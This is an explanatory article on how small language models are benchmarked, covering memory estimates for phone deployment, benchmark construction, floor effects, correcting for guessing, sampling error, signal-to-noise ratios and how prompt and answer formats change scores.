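# Evaluating small language models: how benchmarks are built and whether their scores reflect general ability

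## What small language models are and how a benchmark score is produced

A small language model is a language model that can run on a phone or a laptop, without a data centre. In *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 68 of them, released by 24 organisations between 2022 and 2024. They noted that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and the latest Google and Samsung phones already had one built in. Trying every model by hand is impractical, so app developers and researchers compare models by their scores on fixed sets of test questions, usually summed up in one number.

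### Language models and their types

A language model is a machine-learning system that learns to predict the next word in a sequence (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). More precisely, it predicts the next token, which can be a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Every model works from a fixed list of tokens. The list for Ministral 3, a family of small models from the French company Mistral, has 131,000 entries (*Ministral 3*, 2026). A model assigns each token on its list a probability of coming next, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

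Parameters are the numbers inside the model that turn the text so far into those probabilities, and training adjusts them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that a computer must hold all of them in working memory. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all of which would be considered small today.

Developers train language models in stages and can release the model that each stage produces. In pre-training, they adjust the parameters on a huge body of text until the model predicts the next token well. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test models for reasoning, calls a model with only this training a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training on sample instructions, good replies and rejected replies turns it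 into an instruction-tuned model, which answers the question. A reasoning model has had further training to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same base model to make both an "Instruct" version, which gives short replies, and a "Think" version, which works through a problem first. Alibaba's Qwen3 models combine both kinds in one model, with a setting that turns the reasoning on or off (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026).

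Readers need more than a model's name to know which version was tested. Mistral offers Ministral 3 in three sizes, each with base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the paper *Ministral 3* lists 60.1 for the base model with 3 billion parameters and 83.0 for the instruction-tuned version. Some of that gap may come from the test conditions, since the paper lists two worked examples in the prompt only for the base model. Either way, readers learn very little by comparing one company's base score with another's instruction-tuned score.

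### How small is small

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small model into a mobile game, sets it at fewer than 3 billion parameters, although its examples include Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at 3.8 billion. Lu and colleagues used a range of 100 million to 5 billion. The testing company Artificial Analysis sets the limit for its "tiny" class at 4 billion in *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, count anything below 10 billion as able to run on a phone or tablet. Product names are no guide, since Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that runs on ordinary consumer devices, on the grounds that better hardware soon makes any parameter limit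 obsolete.

That shifts the matter from parameters to memory. The memory for a model's parameters is their number multiplied by the bits each one takes up. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 28 GB at 32 bits each, 14 GB at 16 bits and 7 GB at 8 bits, by the figures in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), which also lists current phones with 8 to 16 GB in all. Phone software therefore usually runs a quantized build, a version of the model whose parameters take fewer bits, typically four. Lelièvre and colleagues estimate the total like this:

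memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter × 1.25

The estimate adds a quarter to the memory needed for the parameters, to cover working data, and gives the model half of the phone's memory. A cheap phone with 4 GB therefore has 2 GB for the model. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 2 GB holds 2 ÷ (0.5 × 1.25) = 3.2 billion parameters. A 12 GB phone has room for 9.6 billion.

They did not run any model on a phone, and the estimates look somewhat low. For Qwen3.5 9B the formula gives 5.6 GB, but Artificial Analysis, in *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), measured 6.9 GB on an iPhone 17 Pro. It also measured 4.0 GB for Nanbeige4.2-3B and only 2.3 GB for LFM2.5-2.6B, though the parameter counts in their names are close. Besides parameter count, memory use depends on a model's internal design and the length of the text.

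A mixture-of-experts model has some of its parameters in separate groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so its active parameter count is much lower than its total. All the experts have to stay in memory, because the model may use any of them for any token, so the active count doesn't determine how much memory the model needs. Lelièvre and colleagues first assumed that it did, but dropped the idea when they looked at OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

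| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory at about four bits | Time for a standard reply on an iPhone 17 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | all | 2.3 GB, measured | 8.0 seconds |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8 billion | about 1 billion | 5 GB, estimated | 5.7 seconds |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | all | 6.9 GB, measured | more than 25 seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 73 GB, estimated | does not fit |

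A model's active parameter count mostly determines its speed, and its total parameter count determines how much memory it needs. LFM2.5-8B-A1B is tiny by its active parameters, but its total is over the 5-billion limit used by Lu and colleagues. It is still small enough for Artificial Analysis's phone tests, which include any model that fits in 8 GB.

### From one question to a published score

Lelièvre and colleagues tested whether language models know the Kiswahili that a primary-school teacher needs. One of their questions, written in English, is how many consonant sounds the letters *d* and *h* together stand for in the word *fedha*. The options are (A) one, (B) three, (C) two and (D) none, and the right answer is A. A question together with the rule for marking it is called an item. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring procedure, and their Kiswahili benchmark has 135 items.

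Software first combines the question, the options and some instructions into a prompt, the text the model receives. The wording differs between testers. The prompt published in Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* requires the last line of the reply to be "Answer:" and a letter. The model then generates its reply within a token budget, a limit on how much text it may use for the question, including its reasoning.

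To mark the reply to the *fedha* item, a program searches it for a letter, using six text patterns that cover the usual ways of giving one. The reply is marked correct if the letter is A. If the program finds no letter, a separate language model reads the reply and decides whether it points to the right option. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, which is the chance level for such an item. Other items in the set need a written answer, such as one that asks for the Kiswahili term for the negated form of a verb (*ukanusho*). Three language models, each from a different company, judge these replies, and the majority decides. All three agreed on 97.0% of the written answers in Kiswahili.

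Base models need another method because they may never produce an answer letter. Instead of having the model write an answer, testers can compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The item counts as right if the correct answer has the highest probability. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) scored all their tests this way in *DataDecide*.

The benchmark score is the share of items that the model got right. Google's Gemma-4 E2B got 55 of 135 items right in Kiswahili, a score of 40.7%, so each item is worth about three quarters of a percentage point. The score also depends on which answers are included in the total. When Qwen3-1.7B took the English version, the software could read only 97 of its 137 answers, and 52 of those were right, or 53.6%. After a second model read the other 40, the total was 67 right out of 137, and the score fell to 48.9%.

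A suite is a set of benchmarks run together to cover several abilities, and an index is a single number computed from their scores. The phone suite in Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* has five parts: using software tools, following precise instructions, factual knowledge, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The index is the simple average of the five scores. The science benchmark has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point of that benchmark's score and a tenth of a point of the index. The mathematics benchmark has 500 questions, so each is worth 0.04 points of the index. A science question therefore counts about two and a half times as much as a mathematics question, only because the science benchmark is shorter.

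The headline score is the figure that a publisher puts first. When the phone tests launched in August 2026, Nanbeige4.2-3B had a headline score of 63. The figures below it are secondary scores, such as that model's 96% in mathematics and 67% in science, or a cost, an error rate or a range of uncertainty.

### Two reasons for testing small models

Most people who read benchmark scores want to choose a model to use. The developers in *Less Is More* needed one that could write short hints about known words for a game. It had to return every hint in a simple fixed format, whether or not it matched cloud models on benchmarks. Small models were much less reliable at this than large ones. They could add stray markup, translate the field names into another language or stop halfway through. A useful test for this purpose would run the quantized build that will go on the phone, grade complete replies,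 and record memory use and time taken. A model's absolute score matters as well as its rank, because the best small model may still be too weak. In tests by Lelièvre and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B was the best model under 10 billion parameters, but it scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili, so its rank would not make it suitable for helping to teach Kiswahili.

Small models are also used as trial runs for large ones, which take far more computing power to train. A laboratory choosing between two collections of training text can train a small model on each, then train the large model on the collection that gave the higher score. To check how often this works, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and compared the collections in pairs. In about 80% of the 300 pairs, the collection that scored higher at 150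 million parameters also scored higher at 1 billion. Random guessing would be right in 50%.

How well the method works depends heavily on the benchmark. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that small models rank the options most reliably on benchmarks where scores differ widely between models but vary little while any one model is training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They could not reliably estimate how performance improves with size when they tried 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but they could with 256. A difference between two hastily tuned small models may therefore reflect the settings more than the text.

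In a trial run only the order of the options matters. The small models can all be poor, and nobody will ever use them. But ordinary marking often cannot put poor models in order, because of the floor effect: weak models crowd together near zero or the chance level, where the test no longer separates them. Ettinger and colleagues therefore built a separate "Base Easy" suite for decisions that rest on models with less than about 1 billion parameters. It ignores whether the model gets the answer right and measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, in bits per byte of answer text:

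bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

If a small model gives the correct answer, *ukanusho*, a probability of 1 in 256, that is 8 bits over the word's 8 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. A model trained on better text might give it 1 in 16, which is 4 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. Both models would most likely write something else and get no mark, but the second is closer to the correct answer. Magnusson and colleagues found that such probability-based measures made several well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large run's computing power. These measures don't help someone choose a model for a phone, because its users see only what the model writes. Ettinger and colleagues have other suites for the larger training runs and the finished chat models.

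### What a score is supposed to measure

Both uses depend on the score measuring more than performance on the benchmark's own items. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as conscientiousness directly and have to rely on questionnaires.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems, as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and an answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the right number. But each problem also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic. This makes it a combined question, one that a model can answer only by using two or more abilities together, so a wrong answer does not show which ability failed. A question that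 depends mainly on one ability, such as recalling a capital city, is a single-dimensional question. Right answers can also mislead, because models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. This probably points to contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

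Kearns observes that researchers often report a good result in mathematics as though it were a general capability, but users care whether the model can do mathematics outside the test. Generalizing this way is especially risky with small models. In the tests that Mistral ran for *Ministral 3*, its 3-billion-parameter base model beat Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model by 60.1 to 48.7 on MATH. It lost on the other four benchmarks in the comparison, including by almost 20 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. A reader who saw only the mathematics score would have picked the wrong model for most other purposes.

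Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measure what they claim to measure (construct validity), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

A pattern in the results could justify broad conclusions. A test is unidimensional if a single underlying ability is enough to describe the differences between models on it. This depends on the models' answers taken together, so even a test made up entirely of combined questions can be unidimensional. When models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on many others, that tendency can be summarised as a general factor. How much anyone can infer from a small model's score depends on whether such a pattern exists among small models and whether it extends to the work people give them.

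## Choosing tests that can tell small models apart

A pattern across benchmarks can appear only if models score differently on them. On many well-known benchmarks, small models all get similar scores because the makers chose items that would challenge the largest models. A suite for small models therefore has to cover the abilities that matter and include tests on which small models' scores differ.

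### How developers assemble a suite

Ettinger and colleagues describe in detail how they built the suite that guided the training of the Olmo 3 base models. They started with a list of abilities, mainly scientific and medical knowledge, mathematics and programming, and gathered benchmarks for each. The finished suite has 43 benchmarks, more than four times as many as they used for Olmo 2.

The researchers wanted one average score per ability, so they had to decide which benchmarks to group. They collected 23,000 scores from 70 published models and assumed that two benchmarks measure something similar if they rank models in a similar order. A clustering program then merged the most similar benchmarks step by step. The researchers chose when to stop merging and moved a few benchmarks by hand so that each group had a single question format. This left six groups, which therefore reflect question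 format as well as ability: multiple-choice science, other multiple choice, general question answering, mathematics, programming, and filling gaps in code.

They also dropped benchmarks with erratic scores. They cut BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models in training kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one. They removed CruxEval, in which a model predicts the input or output of a program, from the programming average because its score fluctuated so much that it would have dominated the average. This made the average more reliable but narrower, since CruxEval tests a useful ability of its own.

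Developers who consult a suite for months can end up fitting their model to it, so the team did not run Olmo 3 on four of the benchmarks until after its release. On the three mathematics benchmarks used during development, Olmo 3 7B averaged 54.7 and a rival, Gaperon 8B, averaged 16.9. But Gaperon led by 34.1 to 23.7 on the held-out mathematics benchmark, DeepMind Math, which showed that even an average of three benchmarks had not settled which model was better at mathematics.

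### Why tests for large models produce floor effects

An item helps to separate two models only if one of them is more likely to get it right. An item that every small model gets wrong adds nothing, and neither does one that they all get right. People who write benchmarks for the largest models need items that those models still get wrong, so they leave out the easier ones on which small models differ. (Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, makes this precise by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the models from the same answers.)

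In the Olmo 3 results, nine of twelve base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored below 2% on a benchmark of programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. Llama 3.1 8B and MiMo 7B looked almost tied on it, at 0.1% and 1.2%, but they scored 40.4% and 57.0% on HumanEval, an easier programming benchmark.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical benchmarks and found that the gap between large and small models' scores depends on how hard the test is. Its "tiny" class includes a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and its "large" class includes Hermes 4, with 70 billion. On LongHealth, an easy benchmark about long clinical documents, the large models averaged 0.87 and the tiny ones between 0.57 and 0.70. The gap was widest on the easy part of MedConceptsQA, which tests medical coding, where the large models scored 0.945 and the tiny ones 0.414. On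 MedXpertQA, the hardest benchmark, the gap shrank to 0.14, with the large models at about 0.29 and the tiny ones at about 0.15.

The large models score almost twice as high as the tiny ones on MedXpertQA, a set of very hard medical questions, and if lucky guesses account for part of both scores, the difference in knowledge is larger still. Warner and colleagues' conclusion that size brings diminishing returns on such questions may therefore be premature. Size-class averages also hide differences between individual models, which a test suite for small models has to detect. For example, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B had a win rate of 0.483 against the other models, better than the average of 0.455 for the next class up.

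Some models score zero on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. *EasyMath* (Karki, Kamphuis and Frey, 2025) tested six models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, without showing them any worked examples. All six scored 0.00%, and the paper concluded that GSM8K is too hard to be useful for small models. But one of the six, AceMath-1.5B, scored 34.0% on MATH-500, which consists of much harder competition problems, so it can surely do some school arithmetic. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also found most benchmarks too hard for models of about 0.6 billion parameters, yet two base models of that size scored about 60% on GSM8K when the prompt contained four worked examples. The zeros in *EasyMath* therefore probably come from the prompt or the marking. Testers should read some of the replies before dropping a benchmark because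 of a floor effect.

### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test the floor is the chance level, not zero. A simple model of guessing shows how to take it out. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On a four-option test, correcting for guessing turns a score of 40% into (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.20, or 20%, and a score of 60% into 47%. The higher score is one and a half times the lower one before the correction and more than twice as high afterwards. With ten options, 40% becomes 33%, so the same raw score gives a higher corrected score than it does with four.

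The correction never changes the order of models on a single benchmark, but it matters when people compare or average benchmarks with different numbers of options. It also shows when a score contains no information. *Mobile-MMLU* (Bsharat, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.2-1B got 7.5% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge. The corrected score is −2.8%, slightly worse than blind guessing. Scores can fall below chance when some replies contain no readable answer.

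The formula's assumption is crude, since models often have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of four options and then guesses will be right half the time, which the formula converts to knowledge of a third of the answers.

### How many items a test needs

A score also depends on which items happened to go into the benchmark. In Artificial Analysis's phone tests, Nanbeige4.2-3B got 67% on a science benchmark of 198 items. If those items are a random sample of all the questions that could have been asked, the standard error of the score is:

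√(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 198) = 0.033

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.5 points, either way. The model's score on a very large set of such questions could plausibly lie between 60.5% and 73.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many items, or 792. Correcting for chance does not help, because it scales up the error along with the score. On a four-option test, 6.5 points become 8.7.

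Two models that take the same test answer the same items, so it is better to compare them item by item. Suppose the first model alone gets 30 of the 198 items right, the second alone gets another 18 right, and both succeed or both fail on the rest. The first leads by 12 items, or 6.1 points. The margin of error on that lead is about 1.96 × √(30 + 18) ÷ 198, or 6.9 points, so the lead could still be due to the choice of items.

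Running the test again does not solve this problem. Most models pick their words partly at random, so their scores change a little from run to run, and averaging several runs removes that variation. But every run uses the same items. For a model that takes the whole test several times, the error works out as:

error² = (variance between items + variance within items ÷ runs) ÷ number of items

The variance between items reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from one item to the next, while the variance within items comes from chance in each attempt. Repeating the test on the same items reduces only the effect of the variance within items. In the extreme case, a model that always gets the same half of the items right and the other half wrong will score exactly 50% on every run, though it might have scored 45% on a different set of items.

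Karki and colleagues ran three models ten times each on EasyMath, their own benchmark of everyday mathematics. Gemma-3-4B averaged 90.84%, with a 95% range of 90.62% to 91.05%, and they take such narrow ranges as evidence that the scores represent the models' true ability. But the ranges only cover variation between runs. Judging by its percentages, EasyMath has 370 items, which gives Gemma's score a 95% sampling error of about 2.9 points either way, more than ten times the error from repeated runs. Repeated runs are still worthwhile for the weakest models, since SmolLM2-135M scored anywhere from 20.8% to 26.8%.

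### Signal, noise and small-scale rankings

Developers who use small models as trial runs face another source of error. A model's score can rise or fall at random between checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Yang and colleagues' model rose from 36.2% to 40.5% on a programming benchmark between two checkpoints 10,000 training steps apart, while its GSM8K score fell by more than a point.

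Heineman and colleagues proposed a way to compare this wobble with the differences that a benchmark is there to detect. They define three quantities:

- signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score, over a group of models trained with similar computing power
- noise = standard deviation ÷ mean score, over the last few checkpoints of one model
- signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise

If three models finish at 30%, 33% and 36%, the signal is the 6-point gap between the best and worst divided by the mean of 33, or 0.18. If the last checkpoints of a typical model vary around 33% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise is 1 ÷ 33, or 0.03, and the ratio of signal to noise is 6. Because the signal depends only on the highest and lowest scores, one badly broken model could inflate it, but many of the other measures of spread the researchers tried gave similar results. To check their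 definition of noise, they trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, changing only the random starting values or the order of the training text. Benchmark scores that varied a lot between those models also varied a lot between checkpoints, and comparing checkpoints takes much less computation.

The main results cover 465 models of 14 sizes on 30 benchmarks, though the paper's abstract counts 375 models. The small-scale comparisons use DataDecide, a set of models that Magnusson and colleagues trained on 25 text collections. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that the small models rank in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models do.

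Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how models would rank at 1 billion. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good guide to a benchmark's decision accuracy. The ratio of signal to noise did much better, with a correlation of 0.791, so it accounts for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks. The ratio is therefore a useful first check on a benchmark, but it applies most directly to trial runs. Finished phone models differ in more than their training text, and someone choosing among them can seldom get their checkpoints.

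The signal-to-noise ratio can also help to choose which parts of a benchmark to keep. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by this ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. The first 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than all 57, and using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. For AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, using six subtasks instead of the full set raised decision accuracy by 5 points. The researchers apparently picked these subset sizes after seeing the results for every size, so the gains on new models may be smaller.

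A likely explanation is that the noisy subjects contain more errors. An earlier study found errors in at least 5% of items in 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak support, because 20 subjects picked at random would include about seven of the error-prone ones. Filtering also narrows the test, so a score on the best 16 subjects may rank training texts well but no longer measures knowledge across all 57.

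### Text-prediction loss as a smoother measure

When accuracy is near zero or the chance level, choosing different subjects won't help much. Developers can instead use text-prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a given text. Lower loss is better. Bits per byte is this loss, in bits, divided by the length of the text in bytes.

A made-up example shows why loss is smoother. Suppose the right answer is five tokens long and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. It will write the whole answer 3% of the time. If better training raises the probability to 0.6, the model will succeed 8% of the time. On a test of 100 items, a rise from three right answers to eight could easily be luck, but the loss falls from 5 bits to 3.7 bits on every item.

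Heineman and colleagues compared the two measures across their benchmarks, using models with 150 million parameters to predict the order at 1 billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
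| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy predicted the order of the models about as well as chance. Using loss instead helped most on those benchmarks and on programming, where small models get almost nothing right. Loss improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks, but it helped little where accuracy already predicted the order well.

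The paper defines decision accuracy by comparing small and large models on the same measure, so the 90% for MATH means that loss at the small size predicts loss at the large size. This doesn't show that the larger model will solve more problems, because a model can assign the right answer a higher probability than before and still write a wrong one.

Ettinger and colleagues accepted that risk because they had little choice with their smallest trial models. To decide how much web text, code and scientific writing to put in the training data, they trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and measured bits per byte on their "Base Easy" suite. They used the results to estimate which mixture would give the lowest average loss. The method works only for tasks with a known correct answer.

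### Tests built for small models

A competition at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, asked for new tests of scientific knowledge that would work early in training. The organisers were mainly from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. According to TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, small models early in training score so close to chance on standard benchmarks that larger models do not reliably outscore smaller ones. Under the rules in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025), entrants received models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, with checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens of training. A good test had to produce scores that rose steadily during training, kept models in the same order up to 1 trillion tokens, and were higher for a model trained on a mixture rich in science, mathematics and code than for one trained only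 on web pages.

The organisers scored some existing benchmarks to set a baseline:

| Benchmark | Total | Science-rich over web-only (weight 40%) | Steady rise (50%) | Stable order (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-var | 72% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| ARC-Easy | 66% | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SciQ | 63% | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| HellaSwag | 59% | 0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| GSM8K | 57% | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

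HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, had the smoothest curve and the most stable order. By signal and noise alone, it would have been the best of the five tests. But it gave no advantage to the model with the scientific training, so it did not measure what the organisers were looking for. MMLU-var ranked first because it presents MMLU questions as text to complete, without a list of options. SciQ looked good partly because 82% of its questions contain the correct answer word for word, so the organisers decided to exclude such questions.

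The entrants mostly looked for better test questions. *Do you Know your Dataset?*, a winning entry, filtered existing questions by how well they distinguish scientific knowledge from general language skill. It also tried college exam questions and found that small models could not handle the symbol-heavy ones. Another winner, *Early Signals of Scientific Knowledge*, started from the idea that models learn to write fluently long before they learn what is true, and that a test should separate the two. The best student entry, *Early-Stage LLM Evaluation*, ran the competition's models at every available checkpoint and kept the MMLU-var questions that gave a clean signal.

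Choosing items this way can produce a test that works only for the models used to choose them. The organisers guarded against this by keeping the later checkpoints secret. A bigger weakness is that they define scientific knowledge as whatever improves with one training mixture. About two fifths of that mixture was code and mathematics, so a test could do well by measuring coding and mathematical ability. Since the competition uses half-trained models, a winning test may also be of little use for comparing finished ones.

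Bsharat and colleagues designed Mobile-MMLU for finished models. It has 16,186 multiple-choice questions on 80 everyday subjects, such as first aid, cooking and travel. One question is about how to remove oil stains from a driveway. Scores for 22 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters ranged from 34.5% to 75.0%, a wider range than the 45.9% to 71.8% on MMLU. Because Mobile-MMLU has so many questions, the sampling error is under 1 point.

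To get that many questions, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview write them, and people checked samples. Three large models then answered the questions, and when at least two agreed on an answer that differed from the original, it replaced the original. The benchmark therefore partly measures agreement with larger models, even if its scores are widely spread. Some of the spread may also come from the answer format, because small models often favour a particular option letter.

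Filtering out easy questions can bring back the floor effect, as it did in Mobile-MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. Bsharat and colleagues removed questions that a set of smaller models consistently got right, and questions on which the three large models disagreed. The three weakest models scored 34.5%, 35.1% and 38.9% on the full benchmark, but all three scored between 30.8% and 31.2% on the Pro version, too close to separate. The filter was also unfair to the models used to build it. The four small models in that group lost 7.5 to 8.9 points between the two versions, while the other seven small models lost 3.4 to 6.7.

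EasyMath instead uses easier questions. It covers 13 kinds of problem, from adding two numbers to working out a price after two discounts, and models have to write the answer themselves. Karki and colleagues tested 23 models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters, and scores ranged from 1.85% to 95.69%. The test clearly separates models at the lower end, including some that scored zero on MATH-500.

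Several models with 1.5 billion parameters already score above 90% on EasyMath, which leaves little room to tell them apart, and most current phone models are larger than that. An easy test can also rank models differently from a hard one. Qwen2.5-0.5B beat the much larger Llama-3.2-3B on EasyMath by 88.3% to 83.9%, but lost on MATH-500 by 13.0% to 36.2%. The suspicious zeros on GSM8K are a reason to treat the exact MATH-500 figures with care. Still, developers could reasonably pick different models from these results depending on whether they want one to split restaurant bills or to tutor teenagers in algebra, and EasyMath alone would be enough only for splitting bills.

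## How prompts, marking and compression change a score

After choosing the questions, testers have to decide how to prompt the model, how to mark its replies and which build of the model to run. Any of these choices can change a small model's score by 10 points or more.

### Three ways to get an answer

ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, includes one about what Earth's core is mainly made of, with the options (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma and (D) quartz. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses this question to illustrate the two usual ways of testing base models.

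In full-text comparison, the model receives the question without the options. Software then adds each option in turn after the word "Answer:" and calculates the probability the model assigns to it. The most probable option counts as the model's answer. In the letter format, the prompt lists all four options and the software compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D. In a third method, common for chat models, the model writes a reply, which a program or another model then marks.

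Suppose a small base model has picked up from its training text that Earth's core is mostly iron. With made-up figures, the three methods might go like this:

| Method | What the model produces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-text comparison | iron 12%, magma 5%, basalt 1%, quartz 1% | Right |
| Letter format | A 31%, B 27%, C 22%, D 20% | Wrong |
| Free text | "Mostly iron, with some nickel." | Right if the program looks for "iron", wrong if it looks for a letter |

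In the letter format, the model also has to match iron to the letter beside it and answer with that letter. A model that has not learned to do this will score near chance, even on questions it could answer in words. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Gu and colleagues found that the eight weakest of their 15 base models scored close to chance with letters but above chance with full text.

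They also tracked OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model, during training. Its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, while its full-text score was already rising. A developer who looked only at the letter score would have missed this early improvement.

Full-text comparison has problems of its own. A long answer tends to be less probable than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so testers usually divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters. Unusual wording also lowers the probability: "whirlpool bath" is rarer than "bathtub", whatever the question. One correction compares the answer's probability with and without the question:

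adjusted score = ln(probability after the question ÷ probability without the question)

Scoring a model on the full text of each answer doesn't work properly for options such as "none of the above", and it underrates strong models. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when scored on answer letters, but only 69.0% when scored on full text.

### OLMES and the search for a standard

By 2024 the same model could have several very different published scores on the same benchmark. Hugging Face's leaderboard put Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B almost level on ARC-Challenge, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta, which made both models, reported 67.6% and 78.6%. The leaderboard used the full text of the answers and Meta used their letters, yet both sets of results were labelled "25-shot ARC-Challenge", which means only that the prompt contained 25 worked examples.

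OLMES is a standard intended to stop this. For each of ten benchmarks, it fixes the prompt wording, five worked examples and the length correction. It also requires testers to run every model in both formats and keep the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later generation of the same model family, follows this rule.

Keeping the higher score is fairer to weak models, but a table can then mix two kinds of test. In the OLMES results, StableLM2-1.6B beat the much larger OLMo-7B on ARC-Challenge, 50.6% to 46.4%. The smaller model's score came from choosing answer letters, and the larger one's came from the full text of the answers. StableLM2 may know more science, or it may just have learned the letter format. Publishing both scores for each model would make this easier to judge.

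The better format also depends on the question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two formats on 22 models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. These are some of the average scores without worked examples:

| Benchmark | Letters | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
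| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Letters worked better for direct questions. Full text worked better for passages that the model had to complete, because completing passages is closer to what the model does in pre-training. Including up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them.

Lee and colleagues then trained a classifier to pick the format for each question. This raised the score of Qwen3 0.6B on WinoGrande, a test of which of two options a sentence refers to, from about 53% to 81%. Lee and colleagues take such gains as evidence that a fixed format hides some of a model's abilities. But the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. If a model tends to choose A, the classifier could pick the letter format whenever A is right, so the gains may have little to do with the model's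 knowledge.

### Prompts, chat templates and marking errors

Worked examples usually help a base model by showing it what kind of answer to give, but they can also lower scores. *ThinkSLM* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) tested 72 models from six main families on 17 reasoning benchmarks, running every experiment three times. On GSM8K, Qwen2 0.5B scored 37.3% with a plain prompt and 26.4% with five worked examples. The 7-billion-parameter version's score hardly changed, from 87.1% to 86.6%. A prompt that hardly affects a larger model's score may therefore be a poor choice for a smaller model.

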